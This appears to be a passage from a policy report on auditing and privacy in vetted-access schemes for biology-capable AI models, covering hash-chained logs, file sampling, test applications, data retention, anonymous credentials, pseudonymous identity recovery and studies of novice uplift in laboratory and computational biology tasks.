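Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose entry 1 approves the influenza group for OpenAI's Discovery tier, entry 2 records an alert and entry 3 records that a reviewer cleared it. Months later, an employee discovers that the group has had the more powerful Research tier all along, and edits entry 1 to hide the mistake. When the auditor recalculates h₁, the result doesn't match the stored value. If the employee also replaces h₁, h₂ doesn't match, because the company calculated it from the old h₁. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

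A company that controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes in very little time. Somebody outside the company therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor received it every evening, the company couldn't change any earlier entry unnoticed, and the hash would give the auditor no readable information about users. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an external timestamping service or digital signatures for this purpose. They also write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has cut it short, but this works only if the auditor knows what the final hash should be, because a chain missing its last hundred entries still looks consistent.

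A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If a manager gives a friend access over the telephone and makes no entry, the hashes will still match. Ojewale and colleagues accept that the check shows only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". The hashes also don't show whether an entry is true, so they will match even if a reviewer invents a reason for an approval.

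To find missing events, the auditor needs evidence that the company doesn't control alone. The company meters every request so that it can charge for it, and the customer has the invoices. If a university paid for 10,000 requests and the log contains 9,700, then 300 are unaccounted for. The auditor could also send requests from test accounts and check the log for them. If the company randomly fails to log 1% of requests, an auditor who sends 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This would detect a faulty server, but probably not an employee who switched off logging for one account.

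### Sampling files and inventing applicants

An auditor doesn't have to read every application. Greenblatt's formula for catching an attacker's questions works here too. If a share *d* of approvals is defective, and the auditor reads *n* files at random, the chance of finding at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If 2% of approvals are defective, an auditor who checks 150 randomly chosen files has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one defective approval. The formula assumes a large programme and an auditor who recognises every defect. An auditor who recognised only half of them would have a 78% chance. An attacker may need only one defective approval, but if one in 500 were defective, even a perfect auditor would have only a 26% chance of finding one.

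Even if an auditor finds no faults in a sample of files, some of the other approvals may be defective. In a programme with 1,000 approvals, nearly 20 could plausibly be defective even if a sample of 150 files had no faults. If a company has approved only a few organisations, the auditor should read all the files.

A random sample of approved applications would probably contain many from well-known universities and drug companies, which are the easiest to judge correctly. It would make sense to sample unfamiliar institutions and the highest access tier separately. Auditors should also sample rejected applications, because a company can avoid bad approvals by turning away every small laboratory.

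Some checks have to happen at the customer's end. For example, to test whether a university using GPT-Rosalind removes people who no longer need access, an auditor could compare its list of users with its staff records and look for anyone who could still log in months after leaving.

An auditor who only reads files can miss a good liar, whose file will look fine. Larry Wayne Harris's invented laboratory had a letterhead, and his paperwork alone might have satisfied an auditor. Auditors can address this weakness with test applications, in which they make up a scientist, a company and a research project, apply for access and see whether they get it.

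American investigators have tested the licensing of radioactive materials by applying as a fake company. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that its staff had set up such a company and obtained a genuine licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within about a month, without anyone visiting the premises. They withdrew a similar application to a state regulator after the regulator said it would inspect the site. Auditors who only read the commission's files might not have discovered how easily a fake company could get a licence.

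If an AI company approved three of 20 invented applicants in a test, its true error rate for such applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The rate would also depend on how convincing the forgeries were, since a real scientist with a false project would be much harder to detect than an invented company with no website. The auditor should also include honest applications from obscure laboratories, because an AI company that refused everybody would get a perfect score on the fakes.

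Tests that use invented applicants must be authorized by a senior person at the company or by law, because lying on the application form would otherwise breach the company's terms. The company's reviewers must not know about the tests in advance. Once an invented applicant gets access, the auditor could send a few suspicious requests from the account, agreed on beforehand by specialists, and time how long the company takes to react.

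### What providers keep, and for how long

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed which of 20 methods for overseeing how people use AI models could be put into practice by companies now. Ansari関 relied on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, and two cloud services that also offer other companies' models, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock.

Ansari rates checking account holders' identities and linking requests to them as "currently deployable", the best of four ratings. All four companies already do this in some form. The rating means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use. Ansari notes that this identification falls short of the full know-your-customer checks that regulators require.

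Ansari's definition also includes giving regulators or auditors access to the logs under documented procedures, but there is less evidence for this part. The products Ansari lists mostly show logs to the customer's own administrators. The providers' security certificates are useful, but they cover whether a company stores data safely, not whether it should have approved a particular virologist for access.

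Licensing and access control gets the same top rating, again under a generous definition. The category includes OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers, which customers move up by spending between $5 and $1,000. The software that raises spending limits could presumably also enforce a biologist's permissions, but someone would still have to decide who should get them.

Ansari concludes that the building blocks are common but that independently auditable versions of them are rare. That seems right, although the ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five, and Ansari searched the companies' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full.

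Providers' retention periods limit what an auditor can see. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include requests and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for Claude Fable and Mythos, after which the company deletes the data unless it is investigating a safety problem or must keep the data by law. Ansari lists Google's retention periods.

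| Service | Normal retention | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Some business customers can temporarily use Fable without retention |
| Google's Vertex AI | 90 days | 60 days for designated models, including Fable and Mythos |

An auditor who visited once a year would therefore find the conversations behind only about a twelfth of the alerts that Anthropic's staff had dismissed. The company can keep data for longer during an investigation, so conversations that worried its staff would be better preserved, but an auditor looking for missed attacks needs the dismissed ones more. One remedy would be to choose, say, one in 20 dismissed alerts at random on the day staff close them, and keep those conversations encrypted until the auditor has read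 them. This would add to the privacy risks of keeping logs.

Some customers don't let the provider keep any of their content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's computers. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

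Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' approaches to retaining data. The difference should narrow with Anthropic's own alternative, which will also let customers hold the monitoring data. Under either company's customer-held system, the company could show an auditor that an alert had come in and what its staff had decided, but not whether the decision was right. To judge that, the auditor would need the data held by the customer under suspicion.

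The provider could also keep a hash of each conversation, which would let the auditor check that the customer's copy was the original. But a customer who had deleted the conversation could still claim to have lost it, unless the contract required them to keep it.

OpenAI reserves the right to retain and read flagged content from particular customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must warn the customer in writing first. That is fair to a large company with a legal department, but in an eight-person laboratory the warning might go to the person OpenAI is worried about.

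### When access runs through another company

Many customers use a model through a company other than its developer. If a university uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, Anthropic says the retained data "stays in AWS", Amazon's cloud. Anthropic made the model and wrote the usage rules, but an auditor who visited only Anthropic would miss those records.

Cloud companies also add their own rules. Ansari points out that Google logs requests to some models for 60 days regardless of the developer's policy, and runs its own filter on images that customers send to Claude. The same scientist could therefore face different checks on the same model, depending on where they bought access. Ansari regards the cloud company's monitoring as a strength for enforcement because the developer can't switch it off. An auditor would have the cloud company's records and rules to check as well as the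 developer's.

Resellers make the problem worse. Suppose a university buys access from a software company that buys it from the cloud provider hosting the developer's model. The university knows the scientist and the software company knows the university, but the cloud provider may know only the software company, and the developer may see even less. In the poxvirus case, Anthropic found more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one reseller's account. Exemptions from logging can also pass down the chain. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer Fable without data retention to their own business customers.

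Ojewale and colleagues propose a partial solution in which each organisation keeps its own log and publishes a signed pointer to the relevant entry, along with a few non-sensitive details. For example, the software company could publish a pointer to its approval of the university, and the cloud provider could attach that pointer to the university's requests. An auditor could then confirm that the entries belong together without reading either company's confidential files.

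The method works only if every company in the chain keeps a log and uses the same identifiers. A reseller that sells access to people in banned countries has a strong incentive to do neither. Developers could require resellers to pass on a code for each end user and let an auditor inspect their files, and could cut off those that refuse. For the most hazardous abilities, it is simpler to forbid resale, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind.

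### Who should do the checking

The company's own staff could do the audit, or it could pay an outside firm, or the state could send inspectors.

| Auditor | Independence | Expertise | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | Weak, since they check their colleagues | Best knowledge of the systems | Few extra people see the records |
| Paid outside firm | Better, but the company may choose and pay it | Good with records, but may need to hire biologists | Depends on the contract, and the firm may also work for rivals |
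| Public inspectors | Strong against the company, weaker against political pressure | Can draw on government weapons experts, but may be short of staff | Can be under a legal duty of secrecy, but scientists may not want the state reading their work |

Ansari argues that companies regulating themselves can't provide the independent authority that would make some technical proofs credible, because the companies under scrutiny also set the standards. This is partly true by definition, since Ansari's category of self-regulation excludes industry schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. Ansari accepts that these schemes could do better, so the argument doesn't count against every audit that industry pays for.

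In aviation, airlines operate the aircraft, one public body regulates them and another investigates accidents. Ansari thinks that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports of incidents and regulators tend to politicise them. In drug safety, the regulator runs the system that collects reports of side effects, so a manufacturer can't withhold them all. An AI regulator could likewise take reports of suspected misuse directly from universities and DNA suppliers, and later check whether the AI company had noticed the same users.

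The way auditors are paid is probably the easiest weakness to fix. A public body could choose the auditor and charge the AI company for the work, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let companies pay their own auditors. Changing the auditor every few years would also help, although a new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

Confidentiality matters more here than in a financial audit because the auditor would see unpublished research, the questions that reviewers considered most dangerous and the patterns that trigger an alert. Attackers could learn from a leak what to avoid. An auditor could publish the error rates and keep the examples secret, which would still be much better than having no figures.

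Combining these options seems better than relying on any one of them. The company's staff have to review alerts every day, because nobody else can react quickly enough. An outside firm could sample the files and replay the log each month. Public inspectors, who already visit laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, would be best placed to run the test applications, because a law could protect them for giving false information in them.

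### Who answers for a vetted user

If a member of the influenza group used an approved account to prepare a pathogen and people died, the scientist would face criminal charges. It is less clear what the university and the AI company would owe the victims, and no court seems to have decided a comparable case.

Contracts place much of the responsibility on the institution. OpenAI makes most organisations cover claims over misused credentials, and it makes customers who opt out of normal logging responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. This is reasonable up to a point, since OpenAI can no longer see most of what those users do. But a contract between OpenAI and a university can't take away the rights of victims who never signed it, and a small laboratory couldn't pay for the consequences of an outbreak even if its contract required it to.

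A fairer approach would assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. The scientist is mostly responsible if they deceived everyone and left no warning signs. The university should be held responsible if the scientist had left months earlier but still had access, or if it ignored concerns that colleagues had reported. The provider should be held responsible if it approved an organisation without doing its own checks, or left a serious alert unanswered for three weeks. More than one of them may be at fault.

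The audit trail would be important evidence in such a dispute, because it would show when the alert arrived, who saw it and what they did. It couldn't show that the model's answers caused the deaths, since the scientist might have found the same information in a library. Ojewale and colleagues note that a trail establishes the order of events, not their causes.

Liability can also make the records worse. A company that expects lawyers to read its log has a reason to record less, and a university that expects a lawsuit may delay reporting a suspicious researcher. Ansari adopts the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's idea of following aviation, where reporting is separate from liability and independent investigators study what went wrong. For access schemes, a law could protect a university from penalties for anything it reports promptly but leave it liable for warnings it conceals.

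## What identification and logging cost in privacy

Auditors want complete logs that can be traced to real people, and would like providers to keep them for more than a month. Such logs would also be useful to thieves, rival researchers and governments. Most of the evidence on how much harm they could do with these logs comes from outside biology.

### What a provider could learn

A provider that checks identities may hold a copy of a scientist's passport and a scan of their face. If somebody steals these, the scientist can replace the passport but not the face. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) warn that biometrics make long-term tracking possible because they stay nearly the same for life. They recommend keeping the scan on the user's phone, which can then confirm to the service that the right person is holding it.

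An access scheme would combine researchers' institutional details with their approved projects and biosafety certificates. The result would be a list of people who can work with dangerous pathogens, which could help someone looking for a scientist to bribe or threaten. The institutional details alone seem less sensitive, because many university websites already list who works on what.

For most scientists, the questions are probably the most sensitive part of the log. The influenza group might paste in an unpublished sequence or a draft grant application. A hospital might describe a child's rare disease in enough detail to identify the child, and a drug company might reveal which treatment it has abandoned.

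Scientists also expose other people's work when they give it to a language model. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's academic plan. More than two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, and over a quarter used it to assess manuscripts, according to the Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). The people who wrote those manuscripts may not have known that OpenAI received a copy.

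A group's messages over time can reveal things that no single message does. If the group stops asking about antibodies and starts asking about patents, it has probably found something worth patenting.

### When the provider is also a rival

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, said his group had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude. According to *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026), Anthropic replied that it hadn't known of earlier work describing the same finding and hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations. Mestre had no evidence that the company had used his group's work.

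OpenAI had faced a similar complaint two weeks earlier, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been putting his drafts on the subject into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the researchers' use had helped improve its models. It later said an investigation had confirmed that their recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result.

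Nobody has shown that either company took a scientist's ideas. But Mestre and Buckmaster had no way to check, and had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

A company could also learn from its users without copying anyone's work. *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (ResearchPOP, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* on this risk. Pooled conversations might reveal which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which lines of work are close to a breakthrough. In a small field, a few people asking about an unusual problem would stand out even without their names. A contract that forbids training on a customer's data may still allow such analysis.

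Access schemes worsen the provider's conflict of interest because scientists are asked to describe their projects in advance and the provider may have to keep records. The provider could reduce this conflict by promising to use safety logs only for safety, keeping them away from its research staff, and letting an auditor see who has opened them.

### Leaks, court orders and false suspicion

No breach of a biology access programme seems to have become public, but hackers have stolen similar records elsewhere. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including fingerprints from 5.6 million. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

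Courts can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered people who had nothing to do with the case, though not customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data. A government investigating a scientist could also demand records, and if a German virologist used an American model, the demand might come from a foreign government. There don't seem to be public figures on how often scientists' records are demanded this way.

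False suspicion can do lasting damage even if no charge succeeds. In 2004 Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called emergency services when his wife died of heart failure. Police noticed laboratory equipment and harmless bacteria that he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors instead charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. An unusual set of questions to a model could look just as odd to someone who didn't know their purpose.

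### Whether scientists hold back

Some scientists already limit what they tell AI tools. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproduction at the University of Münster, uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces parameter and variable names with generic labels, 张 reports. Samuel Mehr of the University of Auckland forbids his students to upload protected information to commercial language models and tells them not to use the models for any part of their research.

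Scientists who take precautions such as removing labels from their code want to protect their ideas, not to avoid safety reviewers, but they also make the records less useful for safety. A reviewer who sees unlabeled code can't easily tell a cautious biologist from someone hiding work on a toxin. So if logging makes honest scientists more secretive, it could make dishonest ones harder to find.

Studies of other chatbot users also suggest that privacy worries change behaviour. Women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often avoided sensitive discussions about reproductive health because they didn't trust privacy law to protect them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a privacy panel made them think more about privacy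 and take more care over what they sent. Neither study measured whether researchers avoid questions because a safety team might read them.

Older studies offer closer evidence of how logging might affect researchers. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed scientists whose federal grants, many for research on sexual behaviour, had come under political attack in 2003. About half said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. However, these scientists had faced public hostility, which is more frightening than a private log.

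Nobody seems to have compared what biologists ask language models with and without logging that identifies them. A provider could test this by randomly assigning volunteer laboratories named or pseudonymous accounts for a few months. The two groups' questions would be easy to compare, but the scientists would also have to report what they had decided not to ask.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Under the GDPR, a provider can check identities and keep logs only if it has a legal basis for each. Consent is one possible basis, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful if a scientist can't do their job without the model. Unless a law required the checks, the provider would probably claim a "legitimate interest" in preventing misuse. It would then have to show that the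 checks were necessary and that the scientist's interests didn't outweigh its own.

The GDPR requires a provider to collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than it needs for that purpose and delete the data once it is no longer needed. The law sets no general retention period, so a provider would have to justify keeping logs for two years instead of 30 days. To reuse safety logs for market research, it would generally need to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or get new consent.

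The law gives stronger protection to health data, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A provider normally needs explicit consent to use a face scan, and should offer another way to prove identity so that people are free to refuse. A hospital needs a legal basis for sending a patient's data to a model, and a contract that limits what the provider does with it. If the provider reads conversations containing that data for its own safety programme, it arguably takes on legal duties to the patient as well.

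The GDPR would complicate parts of Feldman and colleagues' scheme. They want hosts to reject anyone convicted under biological weapons law, but in the EU a company can generally process criminal records only if legislation authorises it. An automatic ban could also be unlawful if it seriously affected a scientist's work, unless an exception applied. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automatic credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A ban might therefore still count as automated if a human reviewer nearly always followed the classifier.

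The law still applies to data in which codes replace names if whoever holds the data can reverse the codes. The same court ruled in 2025 that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it. A provider that let universities keep the names might try to rely on this ruling, but users could still be identifiable from their questions.

Ansari describes the law on monitoring individual queries as less developed than the technology. Protection is often weaker in the United States, which has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. American medical privacy law doesn't usually cover health information that people type into a general chatbot themselves.

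### A token without a name

A university could confirm that someone is an approved virologist without letting the provider learn who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the basic method in the 1980s, and *Anonymous credentials*, an illustrated primer, explains how it works. An access scheme using this method would have five steps.

1. The university checks that the researcher works there and has an approved project.
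2. The researcher's computer picks a long random serial number and disguises it with a second random number, which it keeps secret.
3. The university signs the disguised number with a secret key that it uses only for approved virologists. It knows whose token it is signing but can't see the serial number.
4. The researcher's computer removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original serial number.
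5. The researcher sends the serial number and the signature to the provider. The provider checks the signature with the university's public key and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

An example with small numbers shows how the disguise is removed. Suppose the university publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 55, and the numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power 27 and then cubing the result gives back the original number.

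Suppose the researcher's serial number is 2, the disguise is 7, and each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 55. The researcher's computer works out 2 × 7³ = 686, which leaves 26, and sends 26 to the university. The university raises 26 to the power 27, which leaves 16, and sends 16 back. To remove the disguise, the computer multiplies 16 by 8, because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves 1. This gives 128, which leaves 18, the finished signature. The provider cubes 18 to get 5,832, which leaves 2, so the signature matches the serial number.

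The university has seen only 26 and 16, and the provider only 2 and 18. Real systems use a number hundreds of digits long instead of 55. With a number that large, the university and the provider couldn't match the token to the researcher from the numbers they had seen, even if they compared files.

The technology is already widely used. Apple, Google and the internet company Cloudflare use a version called Privacy Pass, for instance to let people skip the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites an EU discussion paper on using pseudonyms with them.

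A token hides someone only among the other people who hold similar tokens. If the influenza group's eight members are the only approved virologists at their university, the provider knows the user is one of those eight. A national body that signed tokens for every university would hide the members better, but it would hold a much longer list of names.

The text of the questions may also reveal who the researcher is. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. The team removed identifying details, converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for the closest match among earlier conversations by known users. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 users of coding agents, but for at most about 10% of ordinary chatbot users. The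 setting that produced these results also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who weren't among the known users. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

A virologist who works on one protein for years is probably more like the programmers than the average chatbot user, although 30 people is a small sample. To identify the virologist, the provider would also need some earlier conversations under the virologist's real name, but an AI agent with internet access may be able to do it without them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that identified pseudonymous users of the Hacker News forum and participants in Anthropic's interviews from what they had written.

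### Watching someone without knowing their name

If researchers use a new token for every question, each question seems to come from a new person, so the provider can't see that a vaccine project has drifted towards something else, or that several harmless questions add up to a dangerous plan.

A provider that uses anonymous credentials can still ban people. *Anonymous credentials* describes one method, in which each credential contains a secret key. At every visit, the provider sends a new random value, and the user's computer combines it with the key to produce a tag. If the user does something seriously wrong, the provider puts the value and the tag on a list. From then on, every user has to give a zero-knowledge proof that their key could not have produced any tag on the list. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

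Greenblatt's calculation could therefore still hold with anonymous users, as long as each person can get only one key. One detected question would be enough to shut an attacker out. But the provider couldn't piece together a plan from questions that each looked harmless.

To connect a user's requests and block the user without learning their name, a service needs a pseudonym, a code that stays the same from one question to the next. *LLM Tor*, a small software project, gives each account a permanent anonymous token for this purpose, alongside single-use tokens. The longer someone keeps a pseudonym, the more text collects under it and the easier it becomes to work out who they are. Changing the pseudonym every month would be a compromise.

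| How users appear to the provider | Can it ban them? | Can it see patterns over time? | Who can find out the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named account | Yes | Yes | The provider |
| Permanent pseudonym | Yes | Yes | Whoever holds the link between code and name |
| Monthly pseudonym | Yes, with the tag method | Only within a month | Whoever holds the link between code and name |
| Single-use tokens | Yes, with the tag method | No | Nobody, unless the design allows it |

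### Two keys for one name

If a pseudonymous user seems to be preparing an attack, somebody has to be able to find them. Some systems can expose a cheat automatically, an approach that *Revocable privacy* describes as attaching a consequence to a rule about misbehaviour. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, apply it to anonymous paid access to language models. Each request gives the provider one point on the line

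*y* = *k* + *ax*,

where *k* is the user's secret key and *a* changes with each payment ticket. One point isn't enough to work out the line. If someone uses the same ticket for two different requests, the provider gets two points, can calculate *k* and can claim the user's deposit.

This works because software can recognise a reused ticket with certainty. Recognising an attack plan takes human judgment, because no formula can do it. Crapis and Buterin would let the provider destroy a second deposit if a user breached the provider's usage rules, but not keep it, so the provider couldn't profit from false accusations. The user would stay anonymous, which is acceptable for spam but not for a planned attack.

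A scheme could instead require two separate bodies to agree before anyone learned the name. When the university approved a researcher, it would encrypt their name and attach the encrypted name to the pseudonym. A panel of biosecurity specialists would hold a random number, *A*, and a court would hold *K* − *A*, where *K* is the key that decrypts the name. Neither body could learn anything about the key from its own number, but adding the two numbers would give the key.

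If the provider's reviewers found a serious case, they would send the relevant conversations to the panel without the researcher's name. The panel would decide whether the content was dangerous, and the court would decide whether the evidence justified identifying the researcher. If both agreed, they would combine their numbers to recover the name and give it to the police or the university's safety officer, not to the AI company. The researcher should normally find out afterwards and be able to challenge the decision. The panel and the court should also publish how many requests they receive and approve.

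In the earlier invented example of a million accounts, 25 harmless users and 15 dangerous ones were still under suspicion after review. Suppose each of the two bodies agreed to identify 10% of the harmless users and 90% of the dangerous ones. If their decisions were independent, they would identify about 12 of the dangerous users (15 × 0.9²) and probably none of the harmless ones (25 × 0.1² = 0.25). In practice, both bodies would read the same file and tend to make the same mistakes.

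The second body could also approve requests without scrutinizing them. From 1979 to 2012, the US court that approves intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, though officials often revised applications before it ruled. Two bodies also take longer to decide than one, so the provider should be able to suspend a pseudonym immediately, which doesn't require knowing the user's name.

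### Collecting less

Most of these gains don't need new cryptography. In the simplest measure, the university keeps the names and gives the provider only a code for each researcher. The provider can still track the activity under each code over time and ask the university about it after a serious alert. But the provider will know which university each code came from. Woodruff and colleagues also warn against assuming that well-meaning public bodies can keep data secure. The university would also need a rule against heads of department asking who had triggered an alert.

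Logging only high-risk requests would leave most users unlogged, because Wybitul estimates that fewer than 1% of queries concern pathogens. It would still record almost all of a virologist's queries, and the provider would not have the harmless-looking questions that might have explained a suspicious one.

Keeping logs for only a short time limits the damage from a breach but makes slow projects harder to spot. A month of logs would have covered much of the bird flu researcher's work with Claude, which lasted several weeks, but not much of a year-long project. Keeping flagged conversations for longer seems a reasonable exception, if the company deletes them once a reviewer clears the user.

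Software can also scan conversations before anyone reads them. In the invented example, people would need to review only about 0.5% of accounts. This protects unpublished ideas from curious employees, but automatic scanning still counts as processing personal data under the GDPR, and it makes mistakes harder to notice. In Liao and colleagues' study, software sorted the messages, which protected the scientists' privacy but left nobody able to check the results by hand, as 许 points out.

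### Oversight that scientists already accept

Supporters of access schemes can reply that scientists who work with dangerous pathogens in the United States gave up much of this privacy long ago by accepting FBI checks and laboratory inspections, and that an identity check for a chatbot is a small demand by comparison.

Research on the American rules gives this reply some support. In a 2010 paper in *PNAS*, Dias and colleagues found that the number of papers and researchers on anthrax and Ebola grew after Congress tightened the rules in 2002. But funding also grew, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before. The rules evidently didn't drive scientists out of the field, but they may have made the work much less efficient.

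The comparison with laboratory rules works best for someone who wants help growing a listed pathogen, because the government has probably checked them already, and less well for a student who only wants to understand how the pathogen spreads. Laboratory rules mostly record what scientists possess and do, whereas a log of their questions to a language model also records guesses, mistakes and abandoned ideas. The closest laboratory equivalent is a scientist's notebook, which normally stays at the university.

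## Whom an access scheme can stop

Honest scientists lose some privacy to identity checks and logs, so it matters which attackers these measures would stop. An access scheme prevents an attack only if the attacker needs the restricted model, can't get access to it and can't find similar help elsewhere. A novice is much more likely to meet those conditions than a state weapons programme or an insider at an approved institution.

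### What novices managed in a laboratory

Most of the good evidence on uplift comes from studies of novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, the largest public one of its kind. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

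The participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

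Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three central tasks. So few people succeeded that this result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

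The partial results favour the group with access to the models. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

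The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and a beginner couldn't easily spot these errors. Participants also didn't use the models fully. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick-looking cells might have got them useful advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The result surprised many specialists. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of people to finish without the models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how many novices would finish without the models and how much the models would help.

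*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work that needs only a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models from the first half of 2025 raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a little over a threefold rise; the paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

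The group with models scored slightly lower on only one of the eight tests, a long virology design task (0.53 against 0.58). For this task, both groups received the main published paper on the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is not very reliable. But if they are right about the paper, much of what a novice gains from a model is help in finding the right source, and withholding the model does less to stop someone who already has that source.

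Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill usually learned by working beside someone who has it. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. But one bomber's success doesn't show how many others failed, and his case is awkward for supporters of access schemes because he did it without a language model.

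### How well the 2025 trials have aged

An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The models available in late 2026 are much better at biology. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, and experts scored 22%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, working without human help, scored 58% on the company's version of the test in September 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, on some of its benchmarks, OpenAI's June model beat every model SecureBio had tested before.

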